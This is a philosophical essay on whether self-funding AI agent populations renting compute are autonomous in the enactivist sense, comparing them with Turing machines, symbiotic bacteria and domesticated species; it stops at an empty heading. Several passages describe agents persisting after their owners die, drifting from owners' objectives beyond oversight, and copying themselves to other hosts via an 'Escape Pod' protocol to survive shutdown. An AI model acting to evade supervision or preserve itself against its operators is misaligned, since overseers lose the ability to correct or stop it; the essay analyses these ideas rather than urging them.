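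The argument is strong against the loop of sensing and moving but weaker against the network that Di Paolo and Thompson describe, because enabling relations have a direction. The metabolism maintains the membrane but not the supply of sugar. This is true whatever an observer chooses to look at, and it is enough to distinguish an inside from an outside.

Closure alone does not make anything good or bad for the system. For that, Di Paolo and Thompson rely on adaptivity, the ability to register whether conditions are getting better or worse and to adjust. A bacterium tumbles about until it is heading towards more sugar, whereas a candle short of oxygen just burns lower. This difference looks real, but it comes from the bacterium's ability to regulate itself rather than from closure. Villalobos and Ward are therefore right that closure alone does not supply a point of view. Their criticism makes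 it harder to show that a system has norms of its own, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, but it does little to weaken the claim that the system maintains itself.

### Could a computer be autonomous in this sense?

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a physical Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, meets the classical enactivist criteria for autonomy. Enactivists have usually treated computers as clearly heteronomous.

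They explain closure by comparing the machine with a thermostat. If the temperature sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator, but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air that the sensor measures, and the circuit closes. Likewise, a machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would be open. A standard Turing machine writes on the tape that it reads, so what it does now affects what it will read later.

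On self-determination, Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that a symbol on the tape triggers a response, but the machine's structure determines which one. One machine may replace a 0 with a 1, while a machine with different rules leaves the 0 alone. They take this idea from Humberto Maturana, Varela's collaborator, who thought it held for every physical system. Pressing the button on a tape recorder, for instance, triggers the recorder without specifying how it works.

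They seem to be right about self-determination. If everything responds according to its own structure, enactivists cannot use the contrast between instructions and perturbations to distinguish a cash machine from a bacterium. The two differ in where their structure comes from and what maintains it. Engineers designed the cash machine and technicians repair it, whereas the bacterium builds and repairs itself. The case for calling the cash machine heteronomous and the bacterium autonomous therefore has to rest on closure.

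In *Biological Autonomy*, Raginsky (2023) uses control theory to question the same contrast. Raginsky prefers the mathematician Jan Willems's approach, which treats control as a way of connecting systems, without requiring inputs and outputs to be labeled beforehand. On that approach, even if an enactivist showed that an organism has no natural inputs or outputs, the organism could still be subject to control.

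The argument about closure is less convincing. The Turing machine's loop consists of the machine's effects on what it reads next, and most of these are contextual relations, like turning the thermostat's dial. The machine does not make its tape or supply its own power. Villalobos and Dewhurst themselves classify the energy supply as an enabling condition in the wider environment. The machine fits Maturana's older idea of a closed circuit but not Di Paolo and Thompson's idea of a network whose processes keep one another in existence.

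The reply from precariousness succeeds against ordinary computers. Designers normally keep a computer's external power supply independent of its calculations, so the machine would keep running even if those calculations were wrong or achieved nothing.

Villalobos and Dewhurst anticipate this reply and imagine a different machine. It moves around, runs on chemical fuel, and uses its computations to find more. The computations and the fuel supply depend on each other, so a failure in either would stop both. They claim only that such a machine would have some degree of precariousness "or something close to that", and leave aside whether it would have norms or individuality.

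One possible response is that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, a point Di Paolo and Thompson make about computer models in general. This applies well to the 1974 simulation, in which links decayed only because the program was written that way, but not to the fuel-seeking machine, which is a physical device that burns real fuel. Di Paolo and Thompson also say that a computer does not "typically" work through precarious closure, which leaves room for an unusual computer that does.

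A better response is that the machine did not make its own circuits. When the fuel runs out, the computing stops, but the circuits and wheels remain, and someone could refuel the machine a year later. Being able to restart does not by itself set the machine apart from organisms, since bacterial spores can also lie dormant for years, but a bacterium made the spore's structure. The circuits will eventually wear out, and nothing the machine computes will slow this down or replace them, so they lie outside the loop even though everything in it depends on them.

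This response draws on closure of constraints more than on precariousness. If we count only the processes of computing and finding fuel, the machine passes Di Paolo and Thompson's test much as the candle flame does, and it regulates itself better. It fails if we also require it to make or repair the structures that channel its energy. A machine that repaired its own circuits would partly meet that requirement, and it would not have to be made of proteins. Varela wanted a definition of life that did not depend on particular materials, so that it could also cover living systems that people might one day create.

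## Does buying compute close the loop of self-maintenance?

Buying compute closes a loop of processes, but the loop runs on servers that the agents neither make nor repair. How much this matters depends on whether closure must include the structures that channel a system's energy, and on what would happen to the servers if the agents stopped paying.

### A worked case

Suppose ten agents do paid work online. Together they need $150 of compute a day, earn $170 a day and hold $600 in reserve. They rent everything they run on from one host, which operates the servers.

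*A Matter of Time* recommends that anyone who tests for closure should first state what the test is about, where the system's boundary might lie and how long the test will run. Here the test is about whether the ten agents keep running. The proposed boundary takes in the agents and their money, and the period is five years, long enough for servers to wear out. An investigator stops one process at a time and sees what else stops:

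- Compute → work. An agent that is not running cannot do a job.
- Work → income. Customers pay only for finished jobs.
- Income → purchase. Once the reserve has gone, the agents can buy only what they earn.
- Purchase → compute. The host stops running agents that do not pay.
- Customer demand → income. If nobody wants the work, it earns nothing.
- Electricity → compute. Without power, the servers stop.
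- Hardware upkeep → compute. Servers fail, and without repairs the agents eventually have nothing to run on.

Compute, work, income and the purchase of compute form a closed set because each enables another member and is enabled by another member. Customer demand, electricity and hardware upkeep also enable members of the set, but nothing in the set enables them. They are external enabling conditions, like sunlight for Di Paolo and Thompson's plants, and the set is still closed even though it needs them.

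The four processes also appear precarious. If income stopped and nobody else paid, the purchases would stop, then the compute, then the work. With an allowance like the one that keeps the OpenLife agents running, the agents could go on buying compute without earning anything. Purchases would no longer depend on income, so the loop would be broken. The same is true if a sponsor pays nothing now but would step in if the agents ran short. A population therefore has to depend on its earnings to keep running, not just earn more than it spends.

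The test also has to outlast the agents' reserve, which covers four days of compute. In a one-day test, income would seem unnecessary. If only half the customers left, the agents would lose $65 a day and last about nine days, or longer if they slept more. Having a reserve is no objection to closure, since animals live off fat in much the same way.

A one-week test could also make hardware upkeep seem unnecessary, since servers often run for months without repair. Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that a description of closure must cover both fast and slow processes. In an adult mammal, these range from nerve signals, which take a fraction of a second, to bone maintenance, which takes a good part of a lifetime. Leaving out hardware upkeep because nothing broke that week would be the same mistake as leaving out bone maintenance.

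The reserve does not help if the host switches off the servers. The agents would stop immediately with $600 in their wallet, which they could not spend because spending it takes a running agent. Another 30 days of surplus would raise the reserve to $1,200, enough to cover eight days without income, but the agents would still stop as soon as the host shut them off. They could carry on only if they had already set up copies with a second host.

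### A large host and a small one

Suppose first that the host takes in $1.5 million a day. The agents' $150 is 0.01% of that. If they stopped paying, the host would switch them off, rent the capacity to somebody else and keep repairing its servers. Hardware upkeep doesn't depend on the agents' purchases, so it stays outside the loop.

Now suppose the host takes in only $200 a day, $150 of it from the agents. The host is one technician with some servers in a rented room, and her wages, the rent, spare parts and electricity come to $180 a day. Without the agents, the host would take in only $50 and would have to close. The agents' purchases now enable the hardware upkeep, which enables the compute, so the upkeep joins the closed set. The supply of electricity to the room also joins, because it depends on the host paying the bill, but the power grid stays outside. The technician joins only through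 her work there, which would end if the host closed, although she could find another job.

The agents' share of the host's income does not by itself determine whether buying compute closes the loop. If the technician ran the servers as a hobby and would keep them going on $50 a day, upkeep would stay outside the loop even if the agents provided 75% of the income. But a host might close if it lost even a customer that provides 5%.

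On Di Paolo and Thompson's account, the closed unit in the small-host case can be a hybrid of humans and machines. They allow that an investigator may discover further enabling relations and find that a closed network is larger than it first seemed, but the smaller network remains closed. So the agents' four processes still form a loop, and they also belong to a larger loop that includes the technician's labour.

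Montévil and Mossio are stricter. They ascribe closure only to the largest set of constraints known to depend on one another, which here would seem to be the hybrid alone. But they recognize that organisms rely on one another all the time, so under this rule most would not count as separate closed systems. They therefore distinguish direct from indirect dependence. Roughly, one constraint depends directly on another if the second acts on the last step in making or maintaining the first. In their example, some people in a group hunt and others cook. The cooks need the hunters, but further steps come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body, so each person remains a separate system.

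The small host's servers depend directly on the technician who repairs them and only indirectly on the agents, whose money must first be turned into wages and spare parts. By this criterion, paying the technician does not merge her and the agents into a single system. But the agents would be worse off than the cooks if the group broke up, because a cook would still have a body that maintains itself, while the agents without the technician would have software that needs somebody else's server.

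None of this rules out a hybrid in principle. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* allows that systems with organisms as parts, such as symbioses and ecosystems, might be closed, but it is much more doubtful about systems with no living parts. A hybrid of agents and technician might therefore have a better claim to autonomy than the agents alone. This would not vindicate the original claim about the agents, because closure would depend on including a person whose labour they were supposed to do without.

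The agents do exactly the same things in both cases, so it would be strange if they became more autonomous because their host lost its other customers. The cases differ in which larger system the agents belong to, and that depends mostly on the host.

### Paying for a server and making one

The strongest objection to the earning loop is that the agents buy their compute instead of producing it. Even if they earned ten times what they need, they would not have made any of the structures that turn electricity into computation.

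*What makes biological organisation teleological?* explains why this might matter. In a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, the walls of a cylinder and a piston channel the flow of heat so that it does work. The engine runs in a cycle, but unlike a cell, it does not make these structures. The water cycle does affect some of what channels it, since rivers dig their own beds. But it would continue even if they didn't, so it does not determine its own conditions of existence.

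With the large host, the earning loop resembles the water cycle. The agents use compute to do paid work and spend the money on more compute, but every stage relies on servers and payment systems that other people built. The agents' $150 adds slightly to the repair budget, just as a river slightly deepens its bed, but the servers would be there anyway. The small host is a harder case for critics because its servers would not be there without the agents' money, which means the agents do help determine the conditions under which they exist.

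A constraint shapes a process and outlasts it. The money agents pay for repairs is gone once they spend it, so it is an input to the repair, like the spare parts, rather than a constraint on it. The technician's skills and tools are what shape the repair. The agents' budgeting rules do act as a constraint at an earlier stage, since they direct the money and remain after it is spent. But in the upkeep of the servers, the agents' payments have roughly the role that nutrients have in the upkeep of a cell.

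Defenders can reply that animals also take in structures they did not make. Ordinary food is a poor example, because an animal digests the proteins other organisms built and makes its own from the pieces. A rented server is already built when it arrives.

Some sea slugs are a better example. They eat algae and keep the chloroplasts, which capture energy from light, working inside their own cells, for months in some species. The slug did not make the chloroplasts, but they channel energy for it much as a server does for an agent. If relying on a ready-made constraint ruled out autonomy, the slug would not be autonomous. Rosen's stricter requirement might imply this, but closure of constraints does not, because Montévil and Mossio expect external constraints to act on any closed system.

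The reply therefore shows that a self-maintaining system need not make everything it uses, but it gives little support to the claim that the agents maintain themselves. A slug without its borrowed chloroplasts still has membranes, enzymes and muscles that it built and maintains, whereas the agents without the servers have very little that they made themselves.

Their best candidates are the files they write, such as the self-descriptions that the OpenLife agents keep revising. Masumori and colleagues call this rewriting "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". It looks like a small closure of constraints, because a file shapes a run of the model without being used up, and the agent may then rewrite another file that shapes a later run. But a cell has to replace its enzymes as they break down, whereas the agents don't have to keep their files in existence. The host maintains the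 storage, so a file stays as it is if no agent touches it.

A defender might instead question the distinction between constraints and processes. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* points out that constraints also change over longer periods, and treats closure of constraints as a special case of closure of processes. A server is a fixed structure during a single job, but over five years its wear and replacement are processes, so the distinction should not be treated as absolute. Replacing the servers is still outside the agents' loop, though, because the large host would replace them whether or not these agents were customers.

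*A Matter of Time* recommends reporting several kinds of evidence about closure instead of a single yes or no. It lists causal relevance, internal regeneration, controlled external dependence and robustness. The ten agents with the large host would do well on causal relevance, since stopping any of their four processes eventually stops the other three. They would do badly on regeneration, because they renew their funds and revise their files but replace no hardware. They only partly control what they take from outside, since they can decide how much compute to buy but cannot make the host sell it. Their robustness depends on what goes wrong, because they can survive a few days without customers but would stop as soon as they lost the servers.

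### One loop or ten?

The loop might close for the group as a whole or for each agent separately. The average agent earns $17 a day and spends $15, but individual earnings may vary widely. Suppose that six agents earn $25 a day each, the other four earn $5 each, and every agent needs $15 of compute. The group still earns $170 a day, more than the $150 it needs. What happens to the four low earners depends on which of the three wallet arrangements from Qu and colleagues the agents use.

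With separate wallets, each agent starts with $60. The six high earners each gain $10 a day, while the four low earners each lose $10 a day and run out of money after six days. The earning loop closes only for the high earners.

The loop does not really close for the group either. Montévil and Mossio add the condition that a strictly closed set cannot be split into two closed sets, so that two independent systems don't count as one. If we apply the same condition to processes, six agents that each pay for their own compute are six closed sets, not a single self-maintaining system.

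With a shared wallet, all ten agents keep running, because the group's $170 covers its $150 bill. The wallet also lets the group outlast particular members, somewhat as a body outlasts particular cells. If two high earners disappeared, the remaining eight agents would earn $120 and spend $120. If a third disappeared, the remaining seven would lose $10 a day and begin to use up the reserve.

But the group may share nothing more than a wallet, and ten strangers with a joint bank account could pass the same test. If the four low earners do nothing for the others, the group would be $40 a day better off without them. The six high earners could also divide the wallet and each carry on alone.

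The case for a group is much stronger if its members divide the work. Suppose the four low earners check the work of the six high earners, and customers refuse anything unchecked. The high earners then need the checkers in order to earn, and their earnings keep the checkers running, so the loop closes for the group but not for any agent alone. If the agents had separate wallets and the high earners didn't pay for the checking, the checkers would run out of money after six days and the high earners would lose their customers.

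Under the taxed arrangement, an agent pays part of its surplus into a wallet shared with the developer once its private balance passes a set level. Suppose each of the six high earners pays half of its daily surplus, for a total of $30 a day. If the developer keeps the money, the low earners still run out after six days, and the high earners just save more slowly.

The tax could close the loop for the group, but only if the money came back to it, for example by going to the low earners instead. Together they need $40 a day. A tax of half the surplus would leave them $10 a day short, which their combined savings of $240 would cover for 24 days. A tax of two thirds would cover the full $40.

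Qu and colleagues consider separate wallets the strongest protection against outside interference, but they do the least to bind the agents together. A shared wallet makes every member's survival depend on the group's income, but the developer who set it up can withdraw the money. The agents could continue on their daily income if the developer took the whole $600, but they would eventually stop if the developer regularly took more than $20 a day.

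### Freezing and dying

A bacterium that runs out of food eventually falls apart, but an agent that runs out of money may just stop, with its files intact. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents on a blockchain that "can only go bankrupt". Such an agent freezes when it cannot pay for its next transaction and restarts when anyone puts money in its wallet, perhaps decades later. A population of such agents may not be precarious.

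A process that can restart can still be precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, which does not say that the process must stop for good. When the ten agents cannot pay, their compute, work, income and purchases all stop.

Froese (2017), in *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious*, gives death a larger role, as part of what makes life meaningful to the living. He argues that orthodox computationalism, which explains the mind as computation, has failed to grasp this. One reason to agree is that an organism's efforts to stay alive matter because it has no second chance. If anyone can restore a population from a backup, running out of money only interrupts it, and it has much less at stake. On this view, being able to stop is not enough to make a population precarious.

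Gershenson (2009), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, describes death as the irreversible end of a process through the loss of its organisation. A frozen population is not dead by this standard, because its files preserve much of its organisation, but it could still die if somebody deleted every copy. OpenLife's rule is that an agent dies when its budget runs out, but if the files survive, the agent is closer to dormant. The agents already stop many times a day between wakings, and sami left a message for "the next self who wakes up", so a stop alone should not count as a death.

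Whether a freeze becomes permanent depends on whoever stores the agents' files. If the host deletes unpaid accounts after 30 days, the agents could be restarted on day 29 but not on day 31, and they can't do anything while frozen to change that. This differs from the death of a bacterium, whose membrane decays without anyone deciding that it should.

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) offers a way to describe this difference. It distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility by which aspects of a system are built in from the start and which would disintegrate without continual upkeep. It illustrates them with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the computer model called the Game of Life. The ten agents must continually keep their programs running and their income flowing, but the host maintains the servers and stored files.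 The agents' activity is therefore precarious in the relevant sense, but most of the structure beneath it is not.

This argument assumes that a restored population is intact, which may be false. A backup contains the agents' files but not their customers. If the agents were frozen for a year, their customers would probably find other suppliers, and some of their accounts might lapse. Somebody would also have to pay the first $150 before the agents could earn anything. If the customers did not return, the agents would stop again when the donation ran out. A self-funding population can therefore permanently lose its earning loop even when every program can be restarted.

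The frozen agents also need somebody else to pay for their compute and restart them, whereas a bacterial spore can revive by itself when conditions improve.

A population could provide some of this help itself. The OpenLife agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol that lets an encrypted copy of a member move elsewhere once the group agrees that the member's host has died. They also sign digital fingerprints of one another's memories, so that an agent can show it is a continuation of the one they knew. Masumori and colleagues describe these systems as incomplete. If they worked, the group could restore a failed member as long as at least one other member was still running. The ten agents in the example share a host, so if it stopped, none of them would be running to restore the others.

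## Are organisms any less dependent on their niches?

Organisms depend on their niches at least as heavily as AI agents depend on operators. A niche is the part of an environment that an organism needs and partly shapes. Defenders of the agents can build an argument on this:

1. Every organism dies without conditions that it does not control.
2. Organisms are autonomous.
3. So dependence on such conditions cannot by itself defeat autonomy.

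Step 1 is hard to dispute, and enactivists accept step 2 almost by definition, since they modelled autonomy on living cells. In *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, Bich (2019) explains that the two steps do not conflict because a closed network determines some of its own conditions of existence but never all of them. It can therefore set its own boundaries without being self-sufficient.

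The comparison with organisms answers only critics who think that any dependence rules out autonomy. Other critics object to particular kinds of dependence, such as dependence on a supplier who could stop or on working parts that somebody else made. To answer them, a defender of AI collectives' autonomy has to find an organism that depends on something in the same way and is still autonomous.

### Oxygen and air bubbles

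A person without oxygen dies within minutes, and no animal makes its own. Nearly all the oxygen in the air comes from photosynthesis in plants, algae and bacteria. The air holds so much oxygen that photosynthesis would need several thousand years to replace it. If every plant died tomorrow, animals would starve long before they ran short of oxygen. The ten agents in the earlier example have no such reserve to keep them going if they lose their servers.

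Oxygen is also a poor analogy for compute because it is only a raw material. An animal uses it to burn food in cells that the animal built itself. A rented server is more like those cells than like oxygen.

*Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2008) describes the water boatman, an insect that traps a bubble of air with tiny hairs on its abdomen and breathes from it underwater. As the insect uses up oxygen, the oxygen pressure in the bubble falls below that in the surrounding water, and more oxygen diffuses in. An ordinary bubble still shrinks as its nitrogen dissolves into the water, so the insect eventually has to return to the surface for another. Di Paolo suggests that such a bubble could work indefinitely, but this is true only of insects whose dense hairs hold a thin film of air at a constant volume.

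Di Paolo connects the air bubble that an insect uses to breathe underwater with Jonas's idea of needful freedom. The bubble lets the insect stay under for longer, but at greater risk than breathing normally. A new dependence can therefore add to what an organism can do. Similarly, an agent that signs up for a payment service can charge customers, but it then depends on one more service that can fail.

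The insect depends so heavily on the bubble to survive that, in Di Paolo's view, one might call the insect an extended system that includes more than its body. Theorists disagree about this. *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (2019) argues that an organism is a network of processes reaching beyond the body, and treats the body as a biological solution to the problem of keeping that network distinct. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, argue that the extended view rests on a misreading of the theory of autopoiesis, and restate the theory in a way that gives the body a larger role.

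The bubble arguably belongs to the insect's network because the insect traps it and goes back for more air. If a system can extend beyond its body, a defender might also count the large host's servers as part of the agent population, but the agents do nothing comparable for those servers.

### A bacterium that cannot make most of its membrane

The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* lives in special cells inside aphids. Aphids drink plant sap, which contains too little of the essential amino acids, and *Buchnera* makes these for them. In return, according to *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid*, the aphid provides other amino acids and basic metabolites that *Buchnera* can no longer make. *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* reports that *Buchnera* has only 400 to 600 genes, a small fraction of the number in the gut bacterium *E. coli*.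 *Buchnera* cannot multiply outside the aphid's cells, and the aphid cannot reproduce without *Buchnera*.

*Buchnera* has lost almost all its genes for making phospholipids, the main components of a cell membrane. *Targeted disruption of the cls gene in Buchnera aphidicola impairs membrane integrity* (Tan and Shigenobu, 2025) reports 13 core genes for phospholipid synthesis in *E. coli* and one in *Buchnera*. Yet *Buchnera* seems to have an ordinary membrane, and the aphid is the obvious source of the missing lipids.

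To find out what the remaining gene does, Tan and Shigenobu injected young aphids with a synthetic molecule that suppresses it. Within about two days, these aphids contained fewer *Buchnera* than aphids given a control molecule, and many of the normally round bacteria had become distorted or clumped together. The treated aphids later produced about 11 offspring each in their first ten days of giving birth, compared with 27 in the control group. So *Buchnera* still helps maintain its own membrane, and the aphid is harmed when it stops.

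This is awkward for the argument from organisms, because the enactivists' main example of autonomy is a cell that makes its own membrane. In the simplified cell described earlier, metabolism's production of the membrane was one of the two links that closed the loop. *Buchnera*'s metabolism still contributes to its membrane, but most of the lipids probably come from outside the cell.

In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) sequenced the bacteria that live inside planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects. Two strains of the bacterium *Vidania* have the smallest bacterial genomes yet found, with 62 and 68 protein-coding genes of known function. Each can make just one amino acid for its host. Both lack genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them into new proteins. Every cell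 needs these enzymes, so *Vidania* presumably relies on its host for them.

Michalik and colleagues consider these strains nearly as dependent on the host as organelles are. Organelles are the working parts of a cell, and some of them, such as mitochondria, descend from free-living bacteria. Hardly anyone would call a mitochondrion an autonomous organism. A lineage therefore stops being autonomous somewhere between a free-living bacterium and a mitochondrion, apparently by losing the ability to make its own parts.

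It is therefore difficult to defend the agents' autonomy by comparing them to organisms. Animals that breathe oxygen are clearly autonomous, but they do not depend on ready-made working parts. *Vidania* does, which makes it a better match for agents on rented servers, but that dependence also puts its autonomy in doubt.

### Crops and silk moths

Domesticated species are the closest parallel to the agents, because people maintain their niche and could stop. Unlike *Buchnera*, these species have a full metabolism of their own.

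Maize needs people to strip its cobs and sow its kernels. Its wild ancestor scatters its seeds when they ripen, but maize kernels stay on the cob, wrapped in a tight husk. If a cob falls to the ground, the seedlings come up in a dense clump and compete, and few survive to produce seed. As a result, maize doesn't last long in an abandoned field.

The domestic silk moth is even more dependent. The adults cannot fly, and the caterpillars hardly search for food, so keepers bring them fresh mulberry leaves. Keepers kill most of the pupae with heat, because an emerging moth breaks the silk thread of its cocoon. They let a few survive to breed, and so decide which moths reproduce and whether there is another generation.

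A domesticated silk moth caterpillar digests its leaves and builds its own tissues as fully as a wild caterpillar does. It would starve if its keepers stopped feeding it, but while they feed it, it repairs its own membranes and replaces its own enzymes. It is therefore a clear counterexample to one of the standard objection's two assumptions, that anything whose survival depends on another's choice does not maintain itself.

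The parallel with agents has limits. Maize needs people mainly to reproduce, and a growing plant may survive for weeks without them, whereas an agent needs its operator for every step it takes. The caterpillar is more like an agent because it needs regular deliveries, but its keepers provide only food, which it digests itself.

### Agents whose owners have died

Hu and Fangting extend the comparison with domestication by describing agents whose owners have died as feral. Normally, an owner funds the agent's wallet, sets its objective and answers for what it does. The owner may then die or lose the keys to the wallet. If the owner is a DAO, an organisation that its members run by voting on a blockchain, the members may stop taking part. The blockchain does not record the change, and the agent goes on trading and paying its bills.

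The supervision ends, so nobody notices or corrects drift in the agent's behaviour. Meanwhile its memory grows, other models replace the one it started with, and the market rewards whatever keeps it solvent. Hu and Fangting expect that the owner's objective will eventually no longer describe what the agent does, and that in behavioural terms it will have purposes of its own.

This is only a prediction. As evidence of drift, Hu and Fangting cite the Spore.fun agents, whose outlooks diverged after exposure to social media. But Spore.fun's developers were still patching the system, so the case shows that agents can drift, but it doesn't show what they would do without people.

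Hu and Fangting draw two lessons from biology. The first is that feral populations evolve in new directions rather than returning to the wild type. The second is that they do harm because they are good at surviving, not because something has gone wrong with them. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

They also see two limits to the analogy. A government can eradicate feral animals as a last resort, but it has no equivalent option against agents on a blockchain that nobody can halt. Feral animals also establish themselves as breeding populations that escape captivity, whereas a single agent that cannot die would be enough for feral agents to exist.

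Hu and Fangting add that every domesticated species has produced feral populations. This is too strong, because the silk moth has no known feral population, and an ownerless agent is more like a silk moth than a feral cat. A feral cat hunts for itself and doesn't need people, whereas an ownerless agent still needs them to run the blockchain and sell it compute. Its position is like that of a silk moth whose keeper has died but whose neighbours keep delivering leaves because the bill is paid automatically.

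Hu and Fangting acknowledge part of this. They say that the agent lasts as long as somebody keeps the chain running, and describe ways to quarantine it, such as websites refusing to list it and currency issuers freezing its funds. An owner's death therefore weakens the control charge but not the supply charge, since the person who gave the instructions is gone, although the instructions may persist for a while.

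### Do agents shape the conditions they rely on?

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argued in their book *Niche Construction* (2003) that organisms also make the niches they depend on. Through their metabolism, activities and choices, they change the conditions under which they and their descendants live. Earthworms, for example, have bodies better suited to fresh water than to dry land, and they survive in soil partly because their burrowing and digestion change how it holds water. Later generations inherit the altered soil along with their genes.

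Niche construction does not require foresight, and it includes moving to a better place as well as changing the current one. An organism can also create a niche for others, as bacteria did when they first produced the oxygen-rich atmosphere that animals now depend on.

Domesticated species shape their niches through people. Farmers cleared forests and built granaries because maize fed them, so the plant's usefulness helped create the fields it grows in. Agents could shape their niches through their hosts in the same way. The ten agents in the example provide 0.01% of the large host's income, too little to influence what it builds. A thousand such populations would provide 10%, and the host would probably choose servers to suit them.

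Existing agents already shape their niches a little. The original Spore.fun agent attracted its own buyers, and the OpenLife agents looked for platforms that suited them. But in both experiments people did the more consequential work, such as redesigning the token launches and opening the accounts.

Agents therefore seem to pass this part of the comparison, but that is weak evidence that they are autonomous. Every organism alters its surroundings, at least by feeding and producing waste, even those whose autonomy is in doubt, such as *Vidania*.

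Di Paolo suggests another way to think about a constructed niche. Some environments carry the marks of earlier activity and prompt more activity of the same kind, as when termites add to a mound in response to what other termites have built. He holds that such environments can show aspects of operational closure at a collective level without being individuals. The posts, customers and reputations that a group of agents accumulates might work like this. They would help keep the group going, but the result could be a self-renewing pattern of activity rather than a single autonomous system.

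### Holobionts and closed individuals

Biologists and enactivists rarely deny that an organism is autonomous just because it needs another species. Bich explains this by distinguishing two kinds of relationship between organisms. In one, they exchange materials, as when a host and its bacteria swap amino acids. Each uses what it receives in its own processes, so the exchange does not affect where one organism ends and the other begins.

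In the second case, each organism constrains processes inside its partner. Soil fungi that live in plant roots exchange nutrients with the plant across a contact surface within the root cells, and both partners help develop and adjust this surface. Bich calls this cross-control, in the sense in which an enzyme controls a reaction. He argues that both partners can keep their own closure while also forming a larger closed system together.

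The agents' relationship with their host is more one-sided, since the servers constrain everything the agents do and the agents send back only money. Bich's argument supports the autonomy of organisms that have a closed network of their own before they enter such a relationship. The agents may have too little of such a network for the argument to apply to them.

Other writers doubt that we should start from the closed individual. Many biologists now use the term "holobiont" for a host and the microbes that live on or in it. *Inter-kingdom communication and the sympoietic way of life* (2024) describes organisms as groups of several species that sustain one another, and uses "sympoiesis", or making together, for the development of the relationships that form these groups.

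Dengsø and Kirchhoff (2024) objected that enactive and related approaches to the mind privilege individual organisms in a way that biology does not support. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, develop this objection using research on metabolism and gut microbes, which they argue challenges the ideas of self-production, autonomy and operational closure and highlights heteronomy and symbiosis instead. They conclude that enactivism should moderate its commitment to the theory of autopoiesis. A July talk at the AAP 2026 Conference (2026) made much the same argument and called for a new account of how organisms relate to their microscopic parts and their surroundings.

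*Entangled Agencies* (2026) is more conciliatory, proposing that the study of holobionts needs both the enactive focus on individuals and the sympoietic focus on collectives. McGann, in *Facing life*, likewise finds that enactivism describes a living body as both a distinct unity and entangled with its environment. He does not think this tension can be resolved. In his view, an organism becomes an individual by getting involved with particular parts of the world, rather than by separating itself from the world.

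This work weakens step 2 of the argument from organisms, which requires organisms to be autonomous. If Reynolds and Baedke are right that even animals are partly heteronomous, a population of agents cannot be faulted for falling short of complete self-production. But the comparison may then show only that agents and animals both fall short, and it leaves open how far each does.

The holobiont concept also faces opposition within biology. In *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*, Douglas and Inkpen argue that there is no principled reason to draw the boundary around a host and its microbes. A honeybee interacts with flowers as well as with its gut bacteria, and a list of everything that affects it could extend to the organisms that produce its oxygen. The holobiont also includes microbes that don't affect the bee. They prefer the individual host as a clearer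 unit.

Calling agents and operators one hybrid system raises the same problem. If the technician is part of the system, then the customers, the power company and the firm that trained the model might be too. The enabling test deals with this better than the idea of a holobiont does, because it excludes anything that would carry on without the agents, such as a large power company.

### Testing the comparison

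Four questions show how closely each organism matches the agents.

| Case | Does anyone decide on the supply? | Are there alternatives? | Does it shape its niche? | Does it make its own working parts from what it takes in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and oxygen | No | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Water insect and air bubble | No | Yes, it can breathe at the surface | Yes, it traps and renews the bubble | Yes |
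| *Buchnera* and aphid | No | No | Yes, it helps to feed its host | Partly |
| Silk moth and keeper | Yes | Only other keepers | Through its value to people | Yes |
| Ten agents and large host | Yes | Other hosts | Slightly, through payments | Very little |

Only the silk moth resembles the agents in depending on a supplier that can choose to stop supporting it. An aphid cannot choose to stop feeding its *Buchnera* bacteria, and nobody decides whether the air will contain oxygen. The moth shows that an organism can maintain itself while depending on a supplier's choices, but not that it can govern itself under those conditions, since nobody attributes self-government to moths.

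The agents have fairly good alternatives to their host. *Buchnera* cannot leave its aphid, whereas a population of agents with copies of its files elsewhere could move to another host in a day. But the aphid can sometimes do without *Buchnera*. *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* gives the example of an aphid species in which a yeast-like fungus has replaced it. The paper describes extreme gene loss as an evolutionary dead end, because a symbiont that has lost too many genes can no longer serve its host and faces collapse or replacement. The large host could replace the agents just as easily.

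The comparison is weakest on the last question, since the agents, unlike a silkworm, make almost none of their own working parts. Some animals do rely on a ready-made part, as the sea slug relies on its chloroplasts. Bich describes a fish that loses its tongue when a parasite cuts off the tongue's blood supply. The parasite then attaches itself to the stump and serves as the new tongue. But both animals make the rest of their bodies, and even the most reduced *Vidania* still has genes for dozens of the proteins in its ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

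A defender could reply that this standard is too strict, since even Varela did not require every autonomous system to make its own components. Di Paolo extends the idea of autonomy to habits. A habit is a pattern of behaviour that strengthens the brain connections that produce it, and those connections weaken if the person stops. It keeps itself going in a body it did not build, sometimes harming that body, as smoking does. The earning loop looks rather similar, since it keeps itself going on servers the agents did not build and fades if they stop working.

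A habit is a better comparison for the agents than any whole organism, but it supports the case for their autonomy less than their defenders wanted. In Di Paolo's account, a habit depends on a living body that already maintains itself and has needs of its own. The agents have no such body and depend on equipment that people maintain.

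## Does it matter that someone can withdraw the supply at will?

A population can maintain itself even if someone could withdraw its supply, though it may be unfree. The silk moth caterpillar suggests the first point, since it builds its own tissues even though its keeper could stop feeding it. But the caterpillar also needs the food, so its case combines dependence with the keeper's discretion. To judge the discretion alone, we need two cases that differ only in whether someone can withdraw the supply at will.

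### The river and the cable

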